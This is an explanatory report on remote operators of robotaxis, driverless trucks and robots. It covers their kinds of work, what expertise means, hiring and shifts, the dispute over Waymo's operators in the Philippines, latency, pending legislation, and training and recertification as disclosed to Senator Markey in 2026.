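# Experience, Tenure and Turnover among Remote Robot Operators

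## What do remote robot operators do, and what would expertise mean in their job?

Driverless cars and trucks, delivery robots and humanoid robots run on their own software most of the time. Now and then the software encounters a situation it cannot handle, such as a road that a fire crew has just closed, and a person elsewhere looks through the machine's cameras and helps it. This person is a remote operator, a worker who advises, supervises or controls a robot or vehicle from a distance. An intervention is any occasion when an operator advises or controls a robot that had been acting by itself.

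Outsiders know little about the job, and a report from US Senator Edward Markey's office called the operators' role "important and little-understood". Much of the public detail comes from seven companies, including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026), that answered questions from Markey in February and March 2026. Their replies describe the work as the companies see it, and several companies withheld figures as trade secrets.

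### The limits of the system, and the safe stop

Every automated or remotely driven system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Vay, a Berlin company, employs people to drive cars remotely. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), a study with one author on Vay's staff, gives the company's limits for Las Vegas as streets with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or less, daylight, no rain, snow or ice, and a stable data connection.

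When a driverless vehicle meets conditions it wasn't designed for, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2023), expects the software to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", or safe stop. European law, as summarised in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), similarly requires a fully automated vehicle that reaches the edge of its operating domain to stop safely and alert the remote operator, if it has one. The vehicle may move again only after its own checks, or a person, confirm that the cause has gone.

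The safe stop also applies when help does not come. Aurora told Markey that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would, for example, pull off the freeway by itself. Motional, a robotaxi developer, sends field staff when nobody can solve the problem remotely. With this design, a slow operator mostly causes delay, but a mistaken one may do more harm because the vehicle can act on bad advice. Koopman (2025), a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, warns in the essay *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that stops can also be harmful, since dozens or hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews. Koopman adds that the stop depends on the software detecting that it cannot handle a situation, which machine learning does unreliably in unfamiliar scenes.

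### Four kinds of work

Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance. Vay's drivers in Las Vegas sit in front of three screens with a steering wheel and pedals. They hear the street through microphones on the car, and lines on the screen mark its planned path with a margin of one metre on either side. While they train, a safety driver sits in the vehicle and can take control if the software or the remote driver errs. Robotaxi companies limit remote driving or avoid it. Tesla told Markey that its operators may take over directly only if every other option has failed and the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and that they may then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, wrote that it had never used remote driving. It does have a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder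 of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

In remote assistance, the vehicle does the driving. The operator gives information or advice, which the vehicle's software accepts or rejects. In an example from Motional's letter, a car stops at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls and sends a request along with its own plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The software checks the surroundings again when the car is about to move, and the car stays where it is if something is in the path. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, built a prototype tablet interface for this work and tested it with 14 experienced teleoperators. The operator picks a command such as "Bypass from Left", and the car works out the steering. Many requests are simpler.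 Waymo's range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and an exchange typically lasts seconds.

The line between driving and assisting matters to regulators and lawyers, but people draw it in different places. The consortium's definitions, which the French Ministry for Transportation reprints, separate the two by timescale. Steering within a lane or braking for a sudden hazard happens over milliseconds and counts as driving, whereas choosing a lane takes seconds and can count as assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also counts people as driving remotely if they only watch the road but are ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Koopman doubts that any such line holds. In San Francisco, a Waymo assistant told a car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle,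 without serious injury. For current systems, Koopman would call all assistance that involves vehicle motion "driving". Koopman's later post, *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, replaces driving and assisting with six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Koopman seems right that advice can cause a crash, but the older distinction is still useful here because holding a car in its lane through a video link and answering a question about a traffic light require different abilities.

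In supervision, one person looks after several robots at once. The National Academies' *The Impacts of Vehicle Automation on the Public Transportation Workforce* (2022) outlines a concept for transit agencies in which one operator is responsible for several automated buses, helps any bus that cannot get past an obstacle, takes video calls from passengers and watches the cabins. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer single requests and then return to a pool. A supervisor has some idea of what a bus was doing a minute ago but must divide attention among several, while an assistant from a pool can give one car full attention but, as Tener and Lanir note, usually arrives without context.

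Teleoperation is direct control of a robot's movements from a distance, for example through a headset or hand controllers. Demonstration work is teleoperation done to record training data, mainly with robots that have arms and hands. For example, a worker in a headset might make the hand movements for folding a towel while a humanoid robot copies them. Cameras and joint sensors record the attempt, someone shakes the towel out, and the worker folds it again, perhaps a hundred times in a shift. A fumbled fold spoils one recording. If the same worker used the same controllers to free a robot stuck in a customer's kitchen, that would be an intervention. The two categories overlap slightly, since Motional also turns path plans that its operators have reviewed into training data.

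### Why experience in one kind may not carry over

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied flaws in expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that professionals are usually skilled at only some of their tasks. They called this "fractionated expertise". For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

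Remote driving shows the same pattern. Every trainee in the Vay study had held a driving licence for at least two years, but the company judged that insufficient. Safety drivers had to step in most often during the early kilometres. Skill may also be specific to an area. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) found that training without preparation for the particular area was associated with more uneven driving and more safety-critical interventions.

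Someone who has recorded ten thousand towel folds has probably had little practice at suddenly having to make sense of a confusing street scene, and a good remote assistant probably could not simply sit down and drive, though both points are inferences. But Tener and Lanir reasonably point out that standard commands are the same for a car, a shuttle and a truck, so an assistant should be able to switch between vehicles without learning each one afresh. Their proposed workstation, however, has a steering wheel and pedals beside the tablet, so its operator would need the skills both to assist and to drive.

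### What takeover expertise consists of

Takeover expertise is the ability to understand a situation quickly and advise or control the robot correctly, in rare cases as well as common ones.

Control skill is the ability to handle a machine through a screen, with delay. A remote driver cannot feel acceleration, braking or the slope of the road, and finds speed and depth hard to judge on video. Delay makes this worse. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels nearly four metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay would see the road from that far behind the car's actual position, and a command to brake would take about another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. Waymo uses its links only for advice, for which this delay matters far less.

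System knowledge means knowing what the software can and cannot do, especially how it will use an operator's answer. Software that checks a suggested path against its own sensor readings can reject one that leads into a cyclist. But it may be unable to catch a wrong answer about a traffic light if it sent the question because its own reading was uncertain. An operator who trusts the software to catch every mistake will be careless in the cases where it cannot.

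The remaining part is judging unusual situations, such as working out what a fire crew wants or whether children are still crossing to a stopped school bus. This takes time as well as intelligence. Koopman suggests that ten seconds may be enough for a driver who only has to keep going straight on an empty highway, while someone called into real trouble might need 45 seconds or a minute. These figures are estimates rather than measurements.

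The table matches these parts to the four kinds of work. It rests on descriptions of the jobs; nobody measured the entries.

| Kind of work | Control skill | System knowledge | Judgement of unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | All the time | Mainly the limits of the link and the domain | Yes, while the vehicle is moving |
| Remote assistance | Little or none | A great deal | A great deal, usually without context |
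| Supervision of several robots | Only where the job includes taking control | A great deal | A great deal, with divided attention |
| Demonstration work | All the time | Some, chiefly the robot's physical limits | Seldom, as the task is known beforehand |

### Time in the job and cases handled

Tenure is the time a worker has spent in the job so far. Turnover is the share of a workforce that leaves in a year, so if 30 people leave a staff of 100, turnover is 30 per cent. Inferring one from the other can mislead, because a company that has just tripled its staff will have many operators with short tenure even if nobody has left.

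Neither number measures an operator's exposure, meaning how many interventions the operator has personally handled and how varied they were. An invented example shows how much exposure can differ from tenure. One operator has worked nights for three years, at 220 shifts a year and about two requests a shift. That comes to about 1,300 interventions, nearly all for delivery vans blocking the same few streets. A colleague who joined twelve weeks ago has worked 60 busy day shifts at 40 requests each, for a total of 2,400 interventions, including roadworks, closed bridges and two crash scenes. The newer operator has handled more interventions and a wider variety of them.

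Tenure could be a poor measure of exposure at Waymo for two reasons. The company wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an operator answers, so hours on shift don't reliably show how many cases an operator has handled. It also sends each request only to an operator certified for that kind of request, and this certification is the company's own, not a public licence. An operator certified only for simple checks could answer them for years without ever handling a blocked road. Exposure can also become outdated. At Motional, unusual static obstacles made up about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by early 2026, as the software got better at driving around them. An operator who gained experience on the earlier mix of cases has plenty of practice at a problem that operators now seldom see.

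### When practice produces good judgement

Researchers broadly agree that practice can be expected to produce reliable judgement under three conditions, which can be used to assess remote operators' work. Situations must follow regular patterns, so that there are cues worth learning. The person must meet many cases. Feedback must be prompt and clear, so that the person can recognise mistakes. Kahneman and Klein set out all three, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also call for a predictable task with immediate, accurate feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses do well by this standard, while people who pick individual stocks do badly however long they have done it. Kahneman and Klein also found confidence to be a poor guide to accuracy, so an operator's own confidence is not enough to establish expertise. A remote job can most easily fail the feedback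 condition, because an assistant who sends a suggestion and takes the next request a few seconds later may never find out how the last one ended.

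## Who works as a remote operator for robotaxis and driverless trucks, and where?

How much and what kind of practice operators get depends partly on whom companies hire and how they divide the work. A detailed account for the United States comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 3 February 2026, his office sent letters with 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The questions included how many operators each company had, which cities they worked in and whether any were abroad. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the company's operators worked in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Peña could not give their share of the workforce,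 and Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published on 31 March, draws on answers from seven companies. Aurora and Waymo answered on 17 February, four others on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. Only Waymo gave a headcount. All seven declined to disclose how often operators step in, which the report lists first among its findings.

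### Sites and numbers

The table compares what the seven companies told the senator and his staff.

| Company | Where operators work | Who employs them | Licence and driving record | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Vendors oversee the Philippine staff; US employer not in the letter | Driving licence, Philippine for staff there; five clean years | Nine hours, day or night |
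| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Aurora | US licence; five years' driving history, clean record | 12 hours, day or night |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | May Mobility | US licence; record check | Eight and a quarter hours with breaks, daytime |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not in the letter | US licence, except for a few staff with physical disabilities | Not in the letter |
| Nuro | United States, cities not in the letter | Not in the letter | US licence; clean record | Not in the letter |
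| Tesla | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California | Tesla | US licence for at least three years; clean record | 7.5 hours of active work plus breaks |
| Zoox | Several US centres, cities not in the letter | Not in the letter | Driving licence; record check | Not in the letter |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including its senior team. About half of its agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays, sickness and training, a reasonable estimate is 300 to 350 agents in total, with 150 or more in the Philippines. Waymo has not confirmed either estimate.

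May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets for cities and transit agencies, wrote that it employed "a relatively small number" of operators, all at its headquarters. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox gave no numbers. Several companies use more than one site in case one becomes unavailable. The robotaxi company Zoox can move sessions to another centre if one has to close, even for a fire drill, and Tesla's staff in Palo Alto serve as a back-up for its robotaxi service in Austin.

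Nuro wrote that all remote assistants who supervise its vehicles in the United States have always worked in the United States, but this statement does not cover vehicles in other countries. As Waymo expands abroad, it intends to keep a mix of local and international operators so that it can run at all hours. Staff in the Philippines could cover American nights during their own daytime, since midnight in Phoenix is 3 p.m. there, but Waymo has not said whether it schedules its operators that way.

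### What it takes to be hired

The companies' requirements overlap heavily. They ask for a driving licence, check the applicant's driving history or general background, and have rules against drugs and alcohol. Aurora wants the licence mainly for screening rather than as evidence of skill. It explained that a licence lets it look up an applicant's record and exclude people with serious offences, as it does for other operational jobs.

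Companies largely set their own sobriety checks. In the February letter, Markey's office noted that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. Waymo gives 45 per cent of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months. If each selection is purely random, an agent has about a 90 per cent chance of being tested at least once a year. Tesla also tests at random, and Nuro tests regularly, following a pattern taken from federal transport rules. Aurora screens applicants and later tests anyone a manager has reason to suspect. May Mobility's operators fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them.

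The companies differ more in the experience and abilities they look for. Waymo checks colour vision and spatial recognition, which are relevant to reading traffic lights and street layouts through cameras. Its staff in the Philippines must also have level B2 English, the fourth of six levels on the European scale, at which a learner can roughly talk with native speakers without strain. Zoox wants strong computer and communication skills. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers people who have also worked with autonomous vehicles and hold a degree in a related field. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or another in-vehicle job and who know the local driving laws.

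Aurora has filled some of its remote operator jobs by retraining existing workers, including former vehicle operators with commercial driving licences. Their job title suggests they had worked in Aurora's own trucks, in which case they already knew freeways and something about how the software behaves. That looks like the best preparation described in the seven letters, but none of the companies compared how recruits from different backgrounds perform. A former ride-hailing driver knows how pick-up areas in Austin work but may know nothing about what makes the software hesitate, and a robotics graduate could have the opposite problem.

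Together, the entry requirements select for reliable people who drive lawfully, stay sober and can communicate. After hiring them, the company has to find out whether they can make sense of an ambiguous scene in a few seconds, or teach them to.

Public authorities play a small part in this. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews Nuro's assistants in that state and adds them to the company's permits. Markey wanted something closer to the rules for aircraft dispatchers, a regulated profession that helps plan and follow flights from the ground. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because a dispatcher is responsible for a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents answer one request and move on. McNamara is right about this difference, but it concerns how much an operator knows about the vehicle beforehand, and an operator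 who arrives without context may have a greater need for a qualification.

### Employees, vendors and shifts

Aurora's operators are employees who can receive an annual bonus, company shares and benefits. Tesla described its operators as in-house employees, and May Mobility also employs its own. Waymo wrote that "vendor partners" oversee its agents in the Philippines under Waymo's direct supervision, which implies that the vendors employ the agents. The vendors' supervisors help agents in real time and check the quality of their work together with Waymo's programme managers.

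Whether operators work for the company itself or for a vendor could affect their expertise in two ways. Shares in Aurora may give an operator a reason to stay that a vendor's employee lacks. A vendor also adds a layer between operators and the engineers who build the software. When an operator notices that the cars keep misreading a certain kind of roadworks, both the observation and the engineers' explanation have to pass through more people. Waymo's joint quality checks could address this, but the company has not published enough about them to tell.

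Aurora's trucks run at all hours, and its operators work 12-hour day or night shifts. They alternate between four-day and three-day weeks, averaging 42 hours, so staffing each desk around the clock takes four people. Twelve hours is a long time to stay alert if requests are rare, though Aurora requires operators to leave the workstation during breaks and lets them report fatigue and take time off for it. Waymo gives 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM as example shifts, with an hour's overlap at each change. Its agents can log out at any time if they are tired, and the system then sends their tasks to someone else.

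May Mobility has the most detailed break policy of the seven. Operators rest for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work and take a half-hour lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. Tesla's operators work at most five days in a row and must take two 15-minute breaks per shift in addition to lunch.

Shifts also determine what operators see on the road. Most of May Mobility's operators work between 9:45 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the alternative shift starts and ends two hours earlier. They will see school traffic and delivery vans but hardly any drunk pedestrians when bars close. An Aurora specialist on permanent nights sees the reverse. Even after a year, neither would be well prepared to swap with the other.

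### How many vehicles for each operator

Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, and the other six companies did not give one. Waymo's public figures of about 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty work out to roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Fewer than 43 are on the road for each agent, because some cars are always parked, charging or at a depot. But the 70 agents include the senior team, which spends its time on collisions and other events in the field, so the ratio for ordinary requests is higher.

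Dividing trips and miles by the hours agents work avoids counting parked cars. Waymo's fleet provided more than 400,000 paid trips and drove more than 4 million miles a week. Over 11,760 agent-hours, that is about 34 trips and 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. An agent's workload depends on how many trips lead to a request, a number Waymo withheld.

Waymo's agents take requests from a shared queue and do not watch cars, so even at a ratio of 43 cars per agent, the number on duty has to cover only the requests that arrive at the same moment. This works well when requests are scattered but badly when many cars need help at once, for example when a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a district. Zoox said that it guards against this by tracking how busy its operators are in real time. If they have too much to do, it brings in more operators, moves sessions to another centre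 or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. Zoox's operators also monitor the fleet, so their job would differ from that of Waymo's agents even if the two companies had the same ratio.

The number of miles driven per agent will probably rise. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and that it expects this to continue and staffing to follow. This need not mean more work for each agent, since a larger fleet could produce the same number of requests, but without the easy ones.

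### The dispute over operators in the Philippines

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with operators abroad, and it has defended the practice against criticism from members of both parties. Markey's main concerns are delay, security and driving licences. Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, raised similar concerns, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

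Markey argued in the February letter that, because of signal delay, an operator thousands of miles away may be looking at an outdated picture and so give unsafe advice. Waymo replied that the route a signal takes through the network matters much more than distance. Its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay to the cars. Markey's office countered with Waymo's own figures, which put the one-way delay at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the country.

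Both have a point, but the figures Markey's staff collected from other companies weaken his. Motional's operators in Las Vegas receive pictures that are on average 300 milliseconds old, older than the ones Waymo's agents receive in the Philippines, though their answers travel back in 80 milliseconds. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds each way within the United States. Waymo's overseas link still has the slowest round trip of the three, at roughly 500 milliseconds if both directions take the same time, compared with 400 for Nuro and 380 for Motional.

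Moving an agent from Arizona to the Philippines would add about 0.2 seconds to an exchange, which is little compared with the time a person needs to look and decide. If the exchange takes five seconds with an agent in Arizona, a child could step off the kerb during it wherever the agent is, and the car's own sensors would have to detect the child. Markey's staff cited 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues that found problems at 300 milliseconds, but that research concerned remote driving, and the staff conceded that nobody had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

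Rare long delays deserve more attention than typical ones. May Mobility's latency is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Zoox's worst case is 333. Waymo gave Markey only medians, which would not show whether an intercontinental link fails or slows down more often than a domestic one, as it might. Waymo's procedure for such failures is for agents to escalate the problem and for the car to make a safe stop.

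Markey's most dramatic security scenario is that hostile actors physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's agents cannot steer, so an intruder could not simply drive the cars away, but could still send bad advice or leave requests unanswered until stationary cars filled the streets. According to Waymo, each account opens only the functions its holder is certified to use, logging in requires a hardware key, agents may not bring personal devices onto the floor, and work moves to another site when one fails. These are sensible measures against a stolen account or a lost building, but they do not settle another of Markey's objections, that foreign law rather than American law might govern an overseas centre and the data it handles, including video from inside the cars.

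In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification organisation, audit its programme. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres (Waymo did not specify which in its letter) and confirmed that the company's practices matched industry guidance on remote assistance. An audit of this sort shows that a company follows its procedures, but not that its operators give correct answers.

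The dispute over licences bears most directly on skill. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to have a clean driving record and a licence recognised by the Philippine Land Transportation Office, and it trains them in American road rules. Markey's office replied in its report that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test, since the rules of the road differ. The office also asked, but could not determine, whether the operator who gave wrong information before a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus had held a US licence.

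A US licence is weak evidence of skill, though. States issue licences and write their own traffic laws, so a Michigan driver who helps a car in Phoenix has also passed the test of a different jurisdiction from the one where the car is. Vay judged that even two years with a licence did not prepare people for remote driving. Markey's staff accepted Motional's reason for letting a few operators work without a licence, which was that a physical disability prevented them from getting one, so the staff probably did not think that the licence itself made an operator competent.

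A better argument, related to Markey's, concerns driving experience. Someone who has driven in American cities for ten years has seen thousands of school buses, flaggers with stop signs and four-way junctions, and has learned what other people are likely to do next. Neither a theory test nor a course on road rules captures this knowledge, and an agent in the Philippines starts without it. The agent may pick up much of it on the job by watching American streets all day, but how fast that happens is an open question, and neither side offered data on it.

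Waymo scores agents on correctness and on how long they take to handle a request, so it could publish the error rates of its American and Philippine agents for the same kind of request. Comparing their error rates across all requests would be misleading, because the senior team in the United States takes the more complex cases.

Waymo presents that division of labour as a safeguard, but it also affects expertise more clearly than any other feature of the system. Waymo's Event Response Team consists of its most senior and experienced assistants, who respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and gather data for regulators. Concentrating rare events in a small team gives each member more practice at them, which is probably better than having every agent see one collision every few years. But it limits the job for agents in the Philippines, because the most demanding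 work goes to people in another country, however long those agents stay and however well they do.

Whether the agents abroad are legally drivers is a separate question. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* applies Koopman's broad view of driving, under which a single input can be enough. In it, he criticises Waymo for not denying at the Senate hearing that its Philippine agents were drivers. He suggests that a Waymo car waiting for help might be said to drop for a few tens of seconds to Level 2 automation, where a human is still responsible for the driving. If a court agreed, the agents might need whatever licence the state requires of any driver. Waymo's letter to Markey does state that the agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", but Koopman wanted a legally binding statement, and a letter to a senator may not be one.

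### Laws and bills on where operators may work

In February 2026, Markey's office wrote that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. Its source was a 2020 paper by Noah Goodall, so the count could miss newer state laws.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill that a House committee approved 62–2 in May 2026, has advanced further than any other national rule. It would set the first federal framework for driverless trucks and other automated commercial vehicles. Remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers would have to be "physically located within the United States or any territory of the United States", as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), an AI-assisted article on a local news site. According to Cannon's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through* (2026),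 the Department of Transportation would also have to cap the number of vehicles for which one assistant or dispatcher can be responsible at a time, and could require special training or additions to a commercial driving licence. Such requirements would be a big change for a company like Aurora, where a basic licence is now enough.

The cap would be easy to apply to a dispatcher who watches ten trucks. It would be much harder to apply to a pool like Waymo's, where an agent is responsible for one vehicle during a request and for none between requests. The bill covers commercial vehicles, so it would probably not apply to ordinary robotaxis or affect the one known offshore operation.

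The truck companies had little to lose from the location rule. Aurora, whose operators were already in Texas and Pennsylvania, welcomed the framework. In August another developer, Bot Auto, announced that it would use assistants in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

By early November the full House had not voted on the bill, and fewer than 20 working days remained before a new Congress. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before then. Davis writes for Transportation for America, which wants lawmakers to start over, and complains that Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee from January 2027, plans to work from the old text. The rule on operators' location may therefore come back.

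Markey has been working on a separate bill. On 31 March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the bill would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and delay, and require companies to report on their operations. He also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate. Donnelly, who writes a personal blog, describes proposed legislation that would keep operators in the United States, require a local driving licence and limit the number of vehicles per operator, but does not name the bill.

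A similar rule for robotaxis would force Waymo to replace about half of its agents. By the estimate above, it would lose 150 or more experienced people, and their replacements in Arizona or Michigan would have US licences but no experience of the job.

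## How are remote vehicle operators trained, and what do the rules require?

Any replacements for Waymo's agents in the Philippines would first have to complete its training course, but the length of that course is not public. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey in early 2026, only Motional gave the length of its programme, about 60 days. Most of the others listed the stages of their courses but not the hours, and none stated how many requests a trainee handles before working alone. California's rules, rewritten in April 2026, require companies to train and test operators for each kind of task but let the companies decide how much training is enough.

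### From lectures to live requests

Waymo described its course in the most detail. New agents attend lectures on how the driving software works and watch qualified agents answer requests. They practise in a simulator that replays real events, then use the live tools under supervision, and an experienced instructor evaluates them at each level. Agents may answer a given type of request from a car in service only after passing a test for that type.

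Waymo matches the level of training to the difficulty of the situation, so two agents who have finished training may be able to do very different things. One might only check whether cabins are clean, while another suggests paths around a fallen tree. The first probably starts live work much sooner. A newcomer could start on simple requests and learn harder ones on the job, but Waymo has not described how agents usually progress or how many ever handle the hardest requests.

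Shadowing teaches the routine and the common cases, but trainees don't have to decide anything. After watching someone give the right answer, they can easily believe they would have given it too. Replays are better in this respect because trainees must commit to an answer, and the instructor already knows how the event ended. In live work, agents may never learn whether a suggestion was right, so they may get their clearest feedback in the simulator. An instructor can also show a trainee a dozen rare scenes in an afternoon that might take years to come up on shift.

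A plain replay shows only what happened after the original agent's answer. If the trainee suggests a different path, the simulator would have to generate a cyclist's reaction to it, and Waymo has not said whether its simulator can do this.

May Mobility begins with a bootcamp of several days, followed by detailed learning plans and interactive simulations. Assessors then use standard scoring sheets to grade trainees on company procedures and simulator work. Those who pass advise real vehicles under supervision, first on closed roads and then on public roads. The closed roads let trainees see how a real vehicle responds to a poor suggestion without putting the public at risk. May Mobility did not mention another test after the public-road stage, where trainees first encounter live traffic.

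Motional's 60-day program includes classroom teaching, closed-course practice, on-the-job training and instruction with a supervisor watching. Aurora's specialists go through coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments. Because they work 12-hour shifts, they must also complete training in managing fatigue.

Tesla combines classroom teaching with "behind-the-wheel" training, but it didn't specify whether the latter means sitting in a car or practising at the remote controls. Trainees learn to read a vehicle's condition and choose the right command for each scenario. A team lead evaluates them before and after they practise on simulated real-world cases, and they need a passing score to support cars in service. Tesla's operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, so their training has to cover a skill that Motional's and Zoox's agents never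 need.

Zoox did not describe stages of training, but it was the only company to mention extra training whenever its service area grows. It also retrains staff when their tools change. Waymo trains its agents on local road rules and certifies them by type of request, but did not mention certifying them by city. Working in a new city could be harder even for someone who only gives advice, because local habits and road layouts affect what a scene means. For example, an assistant who has learned in Phoenix that a cone in the kerb lane usually means landscaping could misread one in a city where it usually means a burst pipe.

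### What each company discloses

The table shows what the seven companies told Markey and how *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* describes Vay's training. "Not given" means only that the company did not provide the detail in these sources, so it may well have a longer course or a stricter test than the table suggests.

| Company | Length | Stages | Tests before unsupervised work | Later training |
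|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Not given | Lectures, shadowing, replayed events, supervised live work | One for each type of request | Recertification every six months; monthly coaching |
| Motional | About 60 days | Classroom, closed course, on the job, over-the-shoulder instruction | Not given | "Regular and ongoing"; interval not given |
| May Mobility | Bootcamp of several days; total not given | Bootcamp, simulation, closed roads, supervised public roads | Procedures and simulator work | Counselling after poorly handled sessions; interval not given |
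| Tesla | Not given | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | Two evaluations by a team lead | Coaching when an audit finds a gap; interval not given |
| Aurora | Not given | Coursework, shadowing, assisted and hands-on practice | Skill assessments; details not given | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | Not given | Not given | When tools change or the service area grows |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | "Structured qualification programs"; details not given | Not given |
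| Vay (remote driving) | Not given | Theory, private ground, public roads with a safety driver, local area | Proof of control on private ground before public roads | Not given |

### Days, hours and cases

Motional's 60 days of training could be calendar days or working days. If they are calendar days, a trainee who works five eight-hour days a week gets about 43 working days, or roughly 340 hours. If they are working days, the trainee gets 480 hours.

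Neither total shows how much practice the trainee gets with live requests. If half of the 340 hours is live work beside a supervisor, the trainee would handle about 850 requests at five an hour, but only 170 at one an hour. A driverless truck on a familiar freeway may need help so rarely that a trainee could handle only a few dozen requests in a course of the same length. Even a trainee who handles 850 requests might see hundreds of cars stuck behind delivery vans and never deal with a fire crew.

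Calendar days help a manager work out when a recruit can start. Classroom hours measure how much instruction a recruit has received. Live interventions are the closest of the three to exposure. A company can change one of these measures without affecting the others. Two more weeks of lectures would lengthen the course without adding any live interventions, and a trainee who waits a week for a place on the closed course spends seven more days in training without learning anything.

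For this reason, a count of supervised requests by type would be more informative than anything any company has published. The companies probably have these figures, at least for recent trainees. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, May Mobility adds each agent's proposals to the vehicle's log, and Aurora links each session to a specialist's user ID.

### Coaching, errors and recertification

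Once Waymo's agents are working alone, team leads coach them monthly, using a sample of each agent's requests to find gaps in knowledge. All agents must complete recertification training every six months. According to Waymo, an agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs remedial training before returning to live work.

How much an agent learns from these reviews depends on the size of the sample, which Waymo has not published. If an agent handles 800 requests in a month and the reviewers check 40, the agent gets no feedback from them on the other 760. Feedback that arrives three weeks later also teaches little unless the agent can watch the event again. The companies also give quicker feedback. Supervisors at Waymo's overseas sites help agents in real time, Zoox's supervisors comment on their staff's work as they monitor it live, and managers at May Mobility watch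 agents during shifts to check their accuracy and decisions.

Immediate decertification protects the public from an operator who has just shown a gap in knowledge, but it may also discourage agents from reporting their own doubtful answers, for fear of losing certification over an honest mistake. Reviewers who see only a sample of requests depend partly on those reports. Much depends on what Waymo counts as a mistake, which it did not define.

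Aurora focuses more on the cause of an error. It investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result, and it bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. This approach seems better suited to mistakes that several operators are likely to make, such as clicking the wrong button when two look similar. Neither company published its full procedure, so Waymo may also investigate causes and change its tools, and Aurora may also take people off duty.

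May Mobility searches its database for sessions that its agents could have handled better. It turns each one into a training simulation and counsels the agent individually. If the problem persists or is severe enough, it dismisses the agent. The simulations can also help the rest of the team practice, which matters in a small team because each agent meets few rare cases. At Tesla, senior operators review randomly chosen requests, and anyone with a gap in knowledge leaves active duty for more coaching.

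Waymo and Motional also measure speed. Speed matters because a stationary car can block a street, but operators who are timed may look less carefully. Waymo balances this by scoring correctness as well. Motional counts the interactions its agents complete successfully. If "successfully" only means that the car got moving again, a hasty suggestion that happened to do no harm would count as a success.

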